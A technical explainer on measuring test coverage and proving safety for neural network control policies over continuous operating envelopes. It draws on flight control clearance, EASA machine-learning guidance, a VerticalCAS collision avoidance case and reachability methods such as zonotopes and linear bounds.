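# Measuring test coverage over continuous operating envelopes for neural network policies

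## Operating envelopes and the conditions between test points

A neural network policy is a function that takes in what a system observes and outputs the system's next action. Engineers train such policies to fly aircraft, drive cars and move robots. An evaluator can run only a limited number of tests, each at one exact combination of conditions, such as weight, speed and road surface. In service, the policy will meet a continuous range of combinations, and almost none of them will match a test exactly. The evaluator therefore has to judge from a finite set of runs whether the policy is fit for an infinite set of conditions. European aircraft makers were already working on a version of this problem in the 1990s.

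### The terms, with a fighter aircraft as the example

The policy and the machine it steers form a closed loop, because each action changes what the policy observes next. The operating envelope is the declared range of conditions in which people may use the system. Regulators often call it the operational design domain, or ODD. An operating point is a single combination of exact values for all the conditions in the envelope.

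*Hybrid Optimisation Schemes for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite, 2005) provides an example of these terms. It uses ADMIRE, a Swedish simulation model of a single-seat fighter, whose envelope reaches up to Mach 1.2 and 6,000 metres. A conventional control law flies ADMIRE, but the definitions apply unchanged to a neural network. The paper sets the aircraft at Mach 0.4 and 3,000 metres and varies five more quantities within bounds: mass, centre-of-gravity position, pitch inertia, and two coefficients of the aerodynamic pitching moment. An operating point is then a list of seven numbers. In each run, a simulated pilot pulls the stick back sharply and holds it, and the simulation records the largest angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) over ten seconds.

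A requirement turns that recording into a pass or a fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call the requirement a specification and count any violation of it as a failure. For another model fighter, Selier, Fielding and colleagues (2004), in *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, give a limit of 29 degrees. The safety margin says by how much a run met its requirement. With that limit, and with x standing for the operating point, the margin is

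ρ(x) = 29° − (largest angle of attack during the run at x).

A run that peaks at 26 degrees has a margin of 3, and a run that peaks at 31 has a margin of −2. The failure region is the set of operating points in the envelope where the margin ρ(x) is below zero. A test campaign computes ρ at finitely many points. If every result is positive, none of the tested points lies in the failure region, but untested points still might. Tests are adequate for a claim about the policy if they justify that claim.

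### What the tester sets and what the policy reaches

The tester chooses the aircraft's mass, which, like its inertia, stays constant during a ten-second run. The tester can only observe the angle of attack, one of twelve state variables in ADMIRE, because the controller and the pilot change it during the run. Two policies tested at the same operating points may therefore visit quite different states, and a policy can pass every test without entering the states in which it would fail. Speed and altitude are both chosen and observed, since the tester sets their starting values and the aircraft then changes them.

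Evaluators of neural policies still mostly handle the fixed conditions with a grid. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, evaluated policies for a simulated car at three mass scales and three friction scales (0.75, 1.00 and 1.25), with 10,000 runs at each of the nine operating points. One policy, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, failed in 19.3% of runs with mass and friction both at 0.75, and in 20.0% with mass at 0.75 and friction at 1.00. The permitted rate was 5%. This many runs gives a precise estimate of the failure rate at each point (the upper confidence bound on the 19.3% is only 20.3%), but doesn't measure it between points, such as at a mass scale of 0.87. Ten times as many runs would narrow the uncertainty at the nine points without testing any conditions between them.

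### Between the points, outside the range, and off the list

An untested condition can lie between tested points, outside the tested range, or along a parameter that nobody listed. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give an example of all three in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They imagine a learned component that assists during takeoff. Its declared range has two parameters, Mach number from 0 to 0.4 and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

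Inside that range, the component will meet combinations of speed and altitude that its developers never used in training. Kaakai and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect acceptable generalisation to these combinations. This expectation often holds, but a small change in conditions can be enough to make a policy fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) includes pairs of scenes that differ slightly in position, orientation or size, where the same robot policy succeeds in one and fails in the other. An interpolation failure occurs when a policy fails at an operating point that lies between points where it passed.

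Whether a grid catches such a failure depends on the size and shape of the failure region. A grid with spacing h always hits a block that is at least h wide along every parameter, but it can miss a block that is thinner than h along any one of them. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) plotted passing and failing tests for three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and driving a car out of a valley) and found block-shaped failure regions, in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. However, these are small simulated problems, and a block can still be thin enough for a grid to miss.

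A system can meet conditions outside its range because developers set the range wrongly or deliberately kept it narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so a takeoff component fitted to one would meet speeds up to perhaps Mach 0.5. In the same example, the developers have too little takeoff data from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above. A runtime monitor, which checks in service whether the system is still within its tested conditions, can handle both cases by comparing speed and altitude with their limits.

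Monitoring cannot check a parameter that is missing from the list of operating parameters. Suppose the developers collected all their data in similar weather and never recorded air temperature. On a warmer day, the same Mach number and altitude may call for a different response, but the network's input looks ordinary. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and explain that monitoring tends to miss them because, if the developers had been able to detect the difference, they would have put the parameter on the list. An output outside its permitted range sometimes reveals the problem. Testing at more speeds and altitudes will not reveal it if every test is run at the same temperature.

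A great deal therefore depends on who writes the list, and regulators increasingly require one. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the adoption of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD). In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked in a 2026 paper for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". There is less agreement on how to produce a good declaration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for writing the definitions because, it argues, EASA requires them but gives developers no further guidance on producing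 them.

### How European industry cleared flight control laws

Many modern fighters are unstable by design and fly only because a control law corrects them continuously. Before the first flight test, the manufacturer must show, largely by simulation, that the law keeps the aircraft safe under all foreseeable conditions, a process called clearance. In the early 2000s, according to Menon and colleagues, engineers took the lowest and highest value of each uncertain parameter, evaluated the clearance criteria for every combination of these extremes, and repeated this over a grid of flight conditions. The number of combinations at each flight condition doubles with every added parameter, from 32 for five parameters to more than a million for twenty.

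Menon and colleagues raised two objections apart from the cost. The worst combination need not consist of extreme values, and engineers can check only a few selected points of the flight envelope. The first objection held for their own fighter, where the combination that produced the largest angle of attack had an inertia value inside the permitted range, so checking only the extremes would have missed it. It was not easy to find by other means either. A genetic algorithm limited to 5,000 simulations per attempt found it in 8 of 25 attempts and ended close to it in the other 17.

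Yet the industrial rule was reasonable. If the margin only rises or only falls as each parameter increases, the worst case must be at a corner of the parameter ranges, and engineers who know their aircraft often have good reason to expect this. In *Worst-Case Uncertain Parameter Combinations for Flight Control Systems Analysis*, Mannchen, Bates and Postlethwaite tested a control law for a Boeing 747 with three uncertain parameters: mass, and the position of the centre of gravity along two axes. Five values of each gave 125 grid points. They used a stability margin for which values above 1 pass and values below 1 fail. The margin was 1.24 at nominal values and 0.82 in the worst case, which was at the corner that flight mechanics would predict, with the greatest mass and the centre of gravity as high and as far aft as it could go. A separate analysis that did not rely on the grid found the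 same combination. But Mannchen, Bates and Postlethwaite stressed that the grid alone could not guarantee that this was the true worst case.

A finer grid does not always give a more accurate result. In *Improved Computation of Mixed μ Bounds for Flight Control Law Analysis*, Mannchen and Bates searched a range of frequencies for the peak of a robustness measure for a Harrier control law. Their result was worse with 100 grid points than with 50, because the new grid did not contain the old points and none of its points fell as close to a narrow peak as one of the original 50 had. Although frequency is not an operating condition, a grid over mass or speed can miss a narrow dip in the margin in the same way.

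Between April 1999 and September 2002, six research establishments, seven industrial organisations and six universities looked for a better technique than gridding, as an action group of GARTEUR, a European body for aeronautical research. Selier and colleagues report that any technique, old or new, had to answer the question "In which region of the flight envelope is the aircraft safe to fly?" Gridding gives results only at individual points. The group tried five techniques on a model fighter and had flight control specialists from industry rate them. One of the five, μ-analysis, computes a bound on how much variation a closed loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and can clear a whole region of parameters in one test. The specialists thought it potentially more reliable than gridding, but too pessimistic for clearance as it stood and poorly suited to nonlinear criteria such as the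 angle-of-attack limit. They judged an optimiser that searches for the worst case the most promising technique, because it works with any criterion that can be written as a formula, even though it cannot guarantee that it has found the worst case.

COFCLUO, a European project with Airbus as the industrial user, ran from 2007 to 2010. Its *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes this trade-off by dividing clearance methods into "sufficient" and "necessary" ones. A sufficient method tries to clear a whole region. If it succeeds, every point in the region is safe, provided that the simplified model behind the calculation is accurate enough. If it fails, the region may still be safe, because the method may be too conservative to show it. A necessary method searches for a point that violates a criterion. Any violation it finds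 is conclusive for that point, but finding none shows that the region is safe only if the optimiser reached the global worst case. Airbus at the time relied mainly on gridding and random sampling, and wanted either faster detection of worst cases or "a continuously cleared region (rather than a finite set of points)".

More computation can sometimes correct an overly cautious analysis. Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, analysed a passenger aircraft whose mass configuration depended on four parameters: the fuel in two sets of tanks, the payload and the centre of gravity. Their first calculation could not guarantee stability over the full range, even though the aircraft model was stable throughout it. They then had the program split the range into smaller pieces and bound each piece separately, which guaranteed stability everywhere.

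### What a neural network changes

The engineers in these projects had equations for the aircraft and a control law written by other engineers, whose gains followed a known schedule of Mach number and altitude. From these they could tell which corner to suspect, and they had a model on which to run μ-analysis. A trained network has no comparable design to reason from. Its developers can read every weight, but, as Kaakai and colleagues put it, the learning algorithm infers the intended behaviour from data, and nobody specifies or programs it.

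A network's output can change sharply over a small change in input unless training is designed to prevent it, so a passed test is weaker evidence that the policy will behave correctly under nearby conditions. Many policies also have far more inputs than any flight clearance exercise had parameters. A grey camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, and testing every combination of just their minimums and maximums would take 2^10,000 images.

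EASA's caution reflects these difficulties. Its concept paper on machine learning identifies the main challenge as showing that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it has not seen. The agency currently does not accept learned components at the highest levels of criticality, and it leaves reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a control policy, to a later update. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what the group's draft European aviation standard for machine learning lacks for reinforcement learning.

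Evaluators currently use four criteria for adequate testing, each with a counterpart in flight clearance. Some, following the grid approach, consider tests adequate when they have exercised every part of the declared envelope, usually after dividing it into cells. Others clear a region only with a proof that the requirement holds at every point in it, for instance by enclosing every state the closed loop can reach. A third group uses falsification and trusts a policy once a determined search for failures has found none. A fourth group takes a statistical approach, drawing test conditions at random, where possible in the proportions expected in service, and considers the testing adequate when the runs put a low enough upper bound on the probability of failure.

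## The case for covering the declared envelope

Supporters of coverage argue that a regulator, who did not build the system, must judge whether its developers tested it thoroughly. To do so, the regulator needs a written statement of the conditions the system may meet, a count of how many the tests exercised, and a list of those they left out. A developer who reports a million passed runs has supplied none of these, because every run could have tested the same conditions. The list of omissions is the most useful in practice, since each entry describes a test that somebody can run.

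### What EASA asks for

In European aviation, the demand for coverage comes from the second version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, issued in March 2024. Under Objective DM-08, developers should confirm that their test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary "completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if every part of the ODD appears in them, and representative if the parts appear in the right proportions. Under the more detailed Objective LM-16, developers should evaluate the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" before verification can close. They should also check its stability over the whole ODD, meaning whether small input disturbances such as sensor noise upset its output.

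The paper suggests that one way to measure completeness is to divide the input space into hypercubes and count the data points in each. The developer chooses the size of the hypercubes, and according to the paper the assessment will probably need extensive expert judgement. The foreword says the paper is not yet definitive guidance. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA does not specify which metrics would be adequate when an ODD has many parameters.

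The agency also asks for a mathematical bound on how much worse a model will perform on unseen data than on its development data. But it concedes that for large neural networks, such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Counting the conditions that tests have exercised doesn't require such a bound, which makes it attractive to regulators who need something they can check now.

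EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist or work with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference base the rulemaking on the second issue of the concept paper, so DM-08 and LM-16 are a reasonable guide to what binding rules may require.

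In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. In September, EASA suggested questions that other aviation authorities could ask developers, including where the boundaries of the operational domain are and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

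### Counting bins and combinations

To count conditions, an evaluator cuts each continuous parameter into intervals. A bin is one combination of intervals, with one from every parameter. If there are d parameters and the evaluator cuts them into k₁, k₂, …, k_d intervals, then

bin coverage = (number of bins containing at least one test) ÷ (k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d).

Five parameters with ten intervals each make 100,000 bins, and twenty parameters make 10²⁰. Combinatorial coverage avoids this growth with a weaker requirement. Under t-way coverage, every combination of intervals for every set of t parameters must appear in at least one test, whatever values the other parameters have. One test with five parameters covers ten pairs of intervals, so a few tests can cover many pairs.

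| Requirement, for five parameters with ten intervals each | Combinations to exercise | Fewest tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval of each parameter (1-way) | 50 | 10 |
| Every pair (2-way) | 1,000 | between 100 and 121 |
| Every triple (3-way) | 10,000 | between 1,000 and 1,331 |
| Every bin (5-way) | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The figure of 121 comes from a construction with eleven levels. Let a and b each run from 0 to 10, and set the five parameters to a, b, a+b, a+2b and a+3b, all modulo 11. Any two of these values determine a and b, so every pair of levels occurs exactly once for any two parameters. Replacing the eleventh level with any of the other ten gives a pairwise suite for ten levels.

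Pairwise testing assumes that failures depend on one or two parameters at a time. The 121 tests exercise at most 1,210 of the 10,000 triples, so they can easily miss a failure that needs three particular values. The worst case for the Boeing 747 control law was such a combination, with all three parameters at their extremes. A pairwise suite could replace the 125-point grid for that control law with 25 tests, but if the tester assigned the levels at random, the suite would have only a one-in-five chance of including the worst case.

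Stefani and colleagues read LM-16 as a demand for pairwise coverage in this sense. The objective does not fix the width of the intervals, but the score depends heavily on it. A grid with ten evenly spaced levels of each of five parameters contains 100,000 tests, which exercise every bin if each parameter has ten intervals. With twenty intervals per parameter, there are 3.2 million bins, and the same tests exercise 3.1% of them. A coverage percentage therefore means little until someone has justified the widths, ideally from knowledge of how quickly the system's behaviour changes.

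A policy that reads camera images has no short list of input parameters to divide into intervals. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that train a second network to compress the inputs into a few learned features, divide those features into intervals, and count the combinations of intervals that the tests cover. Other methods count activated neurons. The drawback of learned features for a regulator is that an untested combination may not match a plain description such as "heavy and slow", so the gaps are harder to turn into new tests.

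All these counts take the list of parameters as given. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two metrics by de Gelder and colleagues that partly check the list itself. One measures how much of the ODD a set of recorded driving scenarios covers. The other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario categories, so a low score means that vehicles are meeting situations nobody has catalogued.

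### The gaps in a five-parameter grid

Bin coverage ignores where in its bin a test falls, which leaves more room for failures than one might expect when there are several parameters. For example, suppose a grid covers five parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, with ten evenly spaced levels of each, including both ends. The levels are 1/9 (about 0.111) apart. The grid contains 100,000 tests, and its bin coverage with ten intervals per parameter is 100%.

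Suppose the policy fails everywhere inside a ball with a radius just under 0.1242, centred halfway between neighbouring levels of all five parameters. No test falls inside the ball. The nearest tests are the 32 corners of the surrounding grid cell, each half a step (0.0556) from the centre along every axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, each corner is √5 × 0.0556 = 0.1242 from the centre.

The ball is 0.248 across, more than two grid steps along every parameter. It still fits between the tests because it reaches its full width along one parameter only where the other four are at their values at the ball's center. The largest cube inside it is slightly narrower than one step, so it can fit between grid points.

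The volume of a five-dimensional ball is (8π²/15)r⁵, which here is about 0.016% of the envelope. If the tester had drawn the 100,000 points uniformly at random instead, about 16 would have landed in the ball on average, and the chance of missing it would be about one in six million. Yet random testing would get the lower coverage score, because some bins would receive several points by chance and others none, and on average only 63% of the bins would contain a test.

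This comparison favours random testing because the ball sits in a gap between the grid's tests. The grid does better at a corner of the envelope, where flight control engineers often expect the worst case. It has a test at the corner itself, whereas only 1/32 of a ball centred there lies inside the envelope, and 100,000 random tests have a 61% chance of missing that piece.

The covering radius, also called dispersion, measures the largest hole. For a set of tests P, it is the greatest distance from any operating point x in the envelope to the nearest test:

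covering radius = max over x of (min over p in P of ‖x − p‖).

The covering radius of this grid is 0.1242. Placing the ten levels at the midpoints of ten equal intervals would reduce it to 0.112, but the tests would never include an extreme value. No arrangement of 100,000 tests could bring it below 0.071, because 100,000 balls of that radius have less total volume than the envelope. A covering radius of 0.01 would take at least 1.9 billion tests. Even with a small covering radius, passing every test rules out only large failure regions, unless the evaluator also knows how quickly the safety margin can change between points.

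Some other geometric measures are easier to satisfy. One that Stefani and colleagues review is based on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the tests, so new tests inside the hull don't raise the score. For the five-parameter envelope, 32 tests, one at each corner, would earn a full score with nothing tested in the interior. Another measure uses a sphere around each test and can produce coverage above 100%, depending on the radius.

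### Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences

Discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It compares the share of tests in a box with the box's share of the volume, and takes the largest difference over all boxes that have one corner at the origin:

discrepancy = max over boxes B of |(tests in B ÷ all tests) − volume of B|.

The grid has high discrepancy. A box that stops just short of 1 in every parameter fills almost the whole envelope but contains only 9⁵ = 59,049 of the 100,000 tests, so the discrepancy is at least 0.41. For 100,000 random points it is typically below 0.02. Low discrepancy is most useful for estimating an average, such as the failure rate over the envelope, while a small covering radius is more useful for finding a hidden failure region.

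Two common alternatives to the grid test many more values of each parameter. One of them, the Latin hypercube, divides each parameter's range into as many equal intervals as there are tests, here 100,000, and puts exactly one test in each interval. Suppose a policy fails whenever the scaled mass is between 0.85 and 0.88, regardless of the other parameters. The grid has no mass levels between 0.778 and 0.889, so all 100,000 of its tests miss this failure region, which fills 3% of the envelope. Any Latin hypercube of the same size puts about 3,000 tests there. However, a Latin hypercube guarantees even coverage only of each parameter separately, not of their combinations. A set of tests in which all five parameters rise together from 0 to 1 is a valid Latin hypercube, but it leaves nearly every combination untested. Testers avoid this by shuffling each parameter's values independently.

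A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points, computed from binary digits, that fills halves, quarters and smaller fractions of the envelope evenly as it grows. Its main practical advantage is that a tester can extend it and keep all the earlier points, including the worst case found so far. A grid with eleven levels instead of ten needs 161,051 tests and shares only the 32 corners with the old one. Like the finer grid that Mannchen and Bates tried, it can therefore miss a worst case that the coarser grid came close to.

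In theory, the discrepancy of a Sobol sequence of n points over d parameters shrinks roughly as (log n)^d/n, compared with 1/√n for random points. With five parameters and 100,000 tests, the first expression is about 2, which guarantees nothing because discrepancy cannot exceed 1. In practice, Sobol points are usually more even than random ones at this size, but the evaluator has to measure this for the test set they use.

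### Covering a collision avoidance policy

In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied bin coverage to VerticalCAS, a simplified version of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. The policy takes five inputs: the altitude difference between its own aircraft and an intruder, the vertical speed of each, the time until their closest approach, and its previous advisory. It outputs a new advisory on whether and how to climb or descend.

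The researchers divided the time into one-second intervals and the altitude difference into intervals slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. Dividing all five inputs produced 55,296,000 bins. They then merged the nine possible previous advisories into one bin and did the same with the intruder's vertical speed, which left 192,000 bins.

Next they removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. They dropped altitude differences too large for the aircraft to close in the time left. In their scenarios the intruder flies level and the policy's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. The two can come within 100 feet of the same altitude, the threshold for a near mid-air collision, only if the altitude difference is no greater than

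h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet,

where τ is the time left in seconds. With ten seconds left the limit is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds upwards the full 1,500 feet remains relevant. They also dropped diverging encounters, in which the policy's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. These two constraints left 76,416 bins.

The team had about 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. The rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 bins (3.36%), an average of about 300 rows per occupied bin, and into 2,001 of the final 76,416 bins (2.62%). Without the bins, the dataset's size might have made it seem like a thorough test. The analysis also produced a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which the team can convert into starting conditions for new simulations.

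The percentage depends on whether the reductions are sound, and some are sounder than others. The altitude limit is sound if intruders fly level. If an intruder could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the two aircraft could close the vertical gap twice as fast, and the limit at ten seconds would rise from 633 to 1,167 feet. Merging the intruder's vertical speeds depends on the same assumption, so if the declared ODD includes climbing intruders, the count could reach 100% without any tests of them.

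Merging the previous advisories is harder to defend. The researchers reason that this input keeps the advice consistent over time and does not describe the geometry of the encounter, which is what they set out to cover. But the same geometry can produce a different advisory depending on the previous one. In effect there are nine policies, one for each previous advisory, and testing any one of them marks the bin as covered for all nine. A policy that handles a geometry well when there is no previous advice might reverse dangerously when the previous advisory was to climb. This input exists to prevent oscillating advice, but the merged count cannot show whether anyone tested for it.

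Dropping the diverging encounters is also unsafe, because the policy can change the aircraft's vertical speed. Suppose the aircraft is 400 feet below an intruder and descending slowly, with 30 seconds left. If it continues, the gap widens. If the policy wrongly advises a climb and the aircraft averages 800 feet per minute upwards, it reaches the intruder's altitude just as they meet. A test that starts in this bin could expose the error, but the rule on diverging encounters removes the bin from the count. The altitude limit keeps the bin, because it allows for the aircraft turning towards the intruder at full speed. The researchers describe their reductions as conservative, removing only combinations that are provably infeasible or non-critical. That is true of the altitude limit if intruders fly level, as they assume, but not of the rule on diverging encounters.

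The team could have kept the number of bins manageable without either of these doubtful steps. Restoring all nine previous advisories and every diverging encounter would give at most 1,728,000 bins, fewer than the rows the team already had. Larger problems will require harder choices, and the researchers present VerticalCAS as a compact proof of concept for those problems.

### What a covered bin is worth

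The DLR researchers concede that their criterion shows only that a test exercised a bin, not that the policy behaves correctly there. One row of data is enough to cover a bin, so a run that ends in a collision raises the score as much as one that ends safely. Even if the evaluator counts only bins in which every test passed, each bin spans a range of conditions, and the policy can still fail between the tested points. The researchers call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, and suggest combining it with fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors to see whether the tests detect them.

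They also acknowledge that counting all bins equally can direct effort towards conditions that hardly ever occur. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes this the central objection to coverage. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% if the numbers are reversed. He puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, which would make the accuracy in use there 90.7%. Both test sets contain every category, but neither gives an accurate estimate of this figure. Wiesbrock concludes that tests must also match how often each condition occurs in use, which is known as the operational profile.

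His example also partly supports coverage. As he notes, either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions. A tester who had photographed no dogs could not, because there would be no dog result to weight. An evaluator with test results from every bin can recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the expected conditions change, provided each bin has enough tests to estimate its own rate.

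Meeting both demands with a single set of tests is difficult. If a bin accounts for one in a million operating conditions, a tester who samples in proportion to use needs about a million tests to expect a single hit, while a tester who only needs to cover the bin can add a test there directly. Stefani and colleagues propose checking the proportions first and the combinations second, arguing that data added to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. However, a bin stays covered when data is added, whereas tests added to fill rare bins distort the proportions. Keeping two sets of tests, one spread across the bins and one drawn in proportion to use, avoids the conflict.

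## The case for proving safety over whole regions

A policy can fail between the tested points of a fully covered bin, so some engineers conclude that sampling can never establish whether it is safe, and that an evaluator should compute with whole sets of conditions instead. Evans and Armellin (2026) take this view of spacecraft guidance in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, arguing that no number of random simulations can verify a controller's safety.

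The 100,000 grid tests missed the ball-shaped failure region that fitted between them. A correct calculation over the grid cell at the ball's centre could not have shown that cell to be safe, because it covers every point in the cell. However, as with μ-analysis, the bounds used in such a calculation can be too loose to prove that a safe region is safe.

### Safe outputs and safe trajectories

Take a system with a single state variable x, whose next value is

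next x = 0.5x + u,

where u is the policy's action. The policy is a network that computes u = −0.4x. The closed loop is then next x = 0.1x, so the state shrinks to a tenth of its value at every step.

An open-loop property concerns one evaluation of the network. For this policy, one such property is that u lies between −0.4 and 0.4 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. This is easy to prove, but safety also depends on how the action affects the physical system. Suppose the same network controls a system whose next state is 1.5x + u. The open-loop property still holds, but the closed loop now multiplies the state by 1.1 at every step, so a state of 1 grows to about 2.6 in ten steps. A proof of closed-loop safety needs equations for the physical system as well as the network's weights, and it has to track how the network and the system interact over time.

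The same framework can handle conditions that stay fixed during a run, such as mass or friction. The analyst treats each one as an extra state variable that starts anywhere in its declared range and stays constant. A single proof can then cover ranges of both mass and starting speed, although every added variable makes the computation harder.

### Forward reachability

The reachable set contains all the states the closed loop can be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states. For most nonlinear systems nobody can compute it exactly, so tools compute an over-approximation, which certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. The procedure has five steps:

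1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole shape.
3. Push the shape and the output bounds through the equations of the physical system, together with any disturbances, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new shape, once for each time step up to a chosen horizon.
5. Check whether any of the shapes overlaps the unsafe set.

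If none of the enclosures contains an unsafe state, every run from every starting state is safe up to the horizon. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains this by induction. If the enclosure at one step contains every state the system can be in, then applying the equations to it yields every possible state at the next step, and the new enclosure contains all of those.

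### Why the enclosures grow

Suppose the example policy computes its action with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The policy is

u = −0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(−x),

which equals −0.4x for every x. The state starts anywhere in [−1, 1], and the requirement is that after one step it lies within 0.5 of zero. In truth it ends up in [−0.1, 0.1], so the system is safe by a wide margin.

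Plain interval arithmetic records only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. Both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. The term 0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two gives [−0.9, 0.9]. This overlaps the unsafe set, so the analysis is inconclusive. The upper end of 0.9 requires x = 1 in the term 0.5x and x = −1 in the policy, but x cannot be both at once. Evans and Armellin call this the dependency problem. For example, subtracting an interval [a, b] from itself gives [a − b, b − a] instead of zero.

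The error compounds when the analysis repeats the step. Each step multiplies the width of the enclosure by 0.9 and that of the true set by 0.1, so after ten steps the computed bound is 0.35 and the true one is a ten-billionth. If the physical system were 0.7x + u and the policy −0.6x, the closed loop would still be 0.1x, but the interval enclosure would grow by a factor of 1.3 per step. The bound would reach almost 14 after ten steps, and the analysis could not rule out divergence even though the system is very stable.

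Boxes bring another source of error, called the wrapping effect, once there are several state variables. If two variables always have equal values between −1 and 1, the possible states form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around that line is a square. The next step then starts from the square, including states that can't occur.

#### Splitting the starting set

One remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and bound each piece separately, as Roos and colleagues' program did for the passenger aircraft. If the set is cut into four equal pieces, the top piece is [0.5, 1]. On that piece, u is in [−0.4, −0.2] and 0.5x is in [0.25, 0.5], so the next state is in [−0.15, 0.3]. The four results together span [−0.3, 0.3], which proves the requirement.

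With n equal pieces, the upper limit is 0.1 + 0.8/n, so doubling the number of pieces halves the excess over the true limit of 0.1. Getting within 10% of the true limit takes 80 pieces. That is trivial for one variable, but cutting each of six state variables into 80 pieces would produce about 262 billion boxes.

Good verification tools split a region only when they have to. Alpha-beta-CROWN, described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), first bounds the property over the whole box. It then discards the regions where the bound proves the property and halves the others, usually along the variable that appears to affect the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

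#### Keeping track of x

The other remedy is to remember that both terms depend on the same x. A zonotope does this by writing every quantity as a sum of multiples of shared unknowns. Over [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies within 0.25 of the line 0.5x + 0.25, so the analysis writes it as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁, where e₁ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. It treats ReLU(−x) in the same way, with an unknown e₂. Substituting both gives

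next x = 0.1x − 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂,

which lies in [−0.3, 0.3]. The multiples of x have cancelled correctly, and the remaining excess comes only from the bend in each ReLU. A single zonotope does as well here as four intervals.

Linear bounds, the basis of alpha-beta-CROWN, put one straight line below each ReLU and another above it. Over [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and at least αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The policy subtracts ReLU(x) and adds ReLU(−x), so an upper limit on the next state uses the lower line for ReLU(x) and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

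next x ≤ 0.5x − 0.4αx + 0.4(0.5 − 0.5x) = (0.3 − 0.4α)x + 0.2.

Choosing α = 0.75 cancels the x term and leaves a limit of 0.2. The tool optimises such slopes automatically. If it also splits the range at zero, each ReLU is linear on each half, and the result is exact.

| Method | Pieces | Enclosure of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1 | [−0.9, 0.9] |
| Plain intervals | 4 | [−0.3, 0.3] |
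| Zonotope | 1 | [−0.3, 0.3] |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 1 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | 2 | [−0.1, 0.1], the true set |

A Taylor model replaces the straight lines with a polynomial plus a bound on its error. Taylor polynomials need a smooth function, so Evans and Armellin trained their networks with sine units instead of ReLUs. Smoothness also makes splitting much more effective, because halving a region's width divides the error bound of a fourth-order polynomial by 32, compared with 2 for the intervals above.

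Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that approximation can even be avoided altogether. They compute exact reachable sets for networks with memory by giving each ReLU a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so they also let the user cap the number of these variables. The method then assigns the variables to the units whose straight-line approximation would be worst and approximates the rest.

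### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and looks for the states that could lead into it. If an over-approximation of those states contains none of the starting states, the system is safe.

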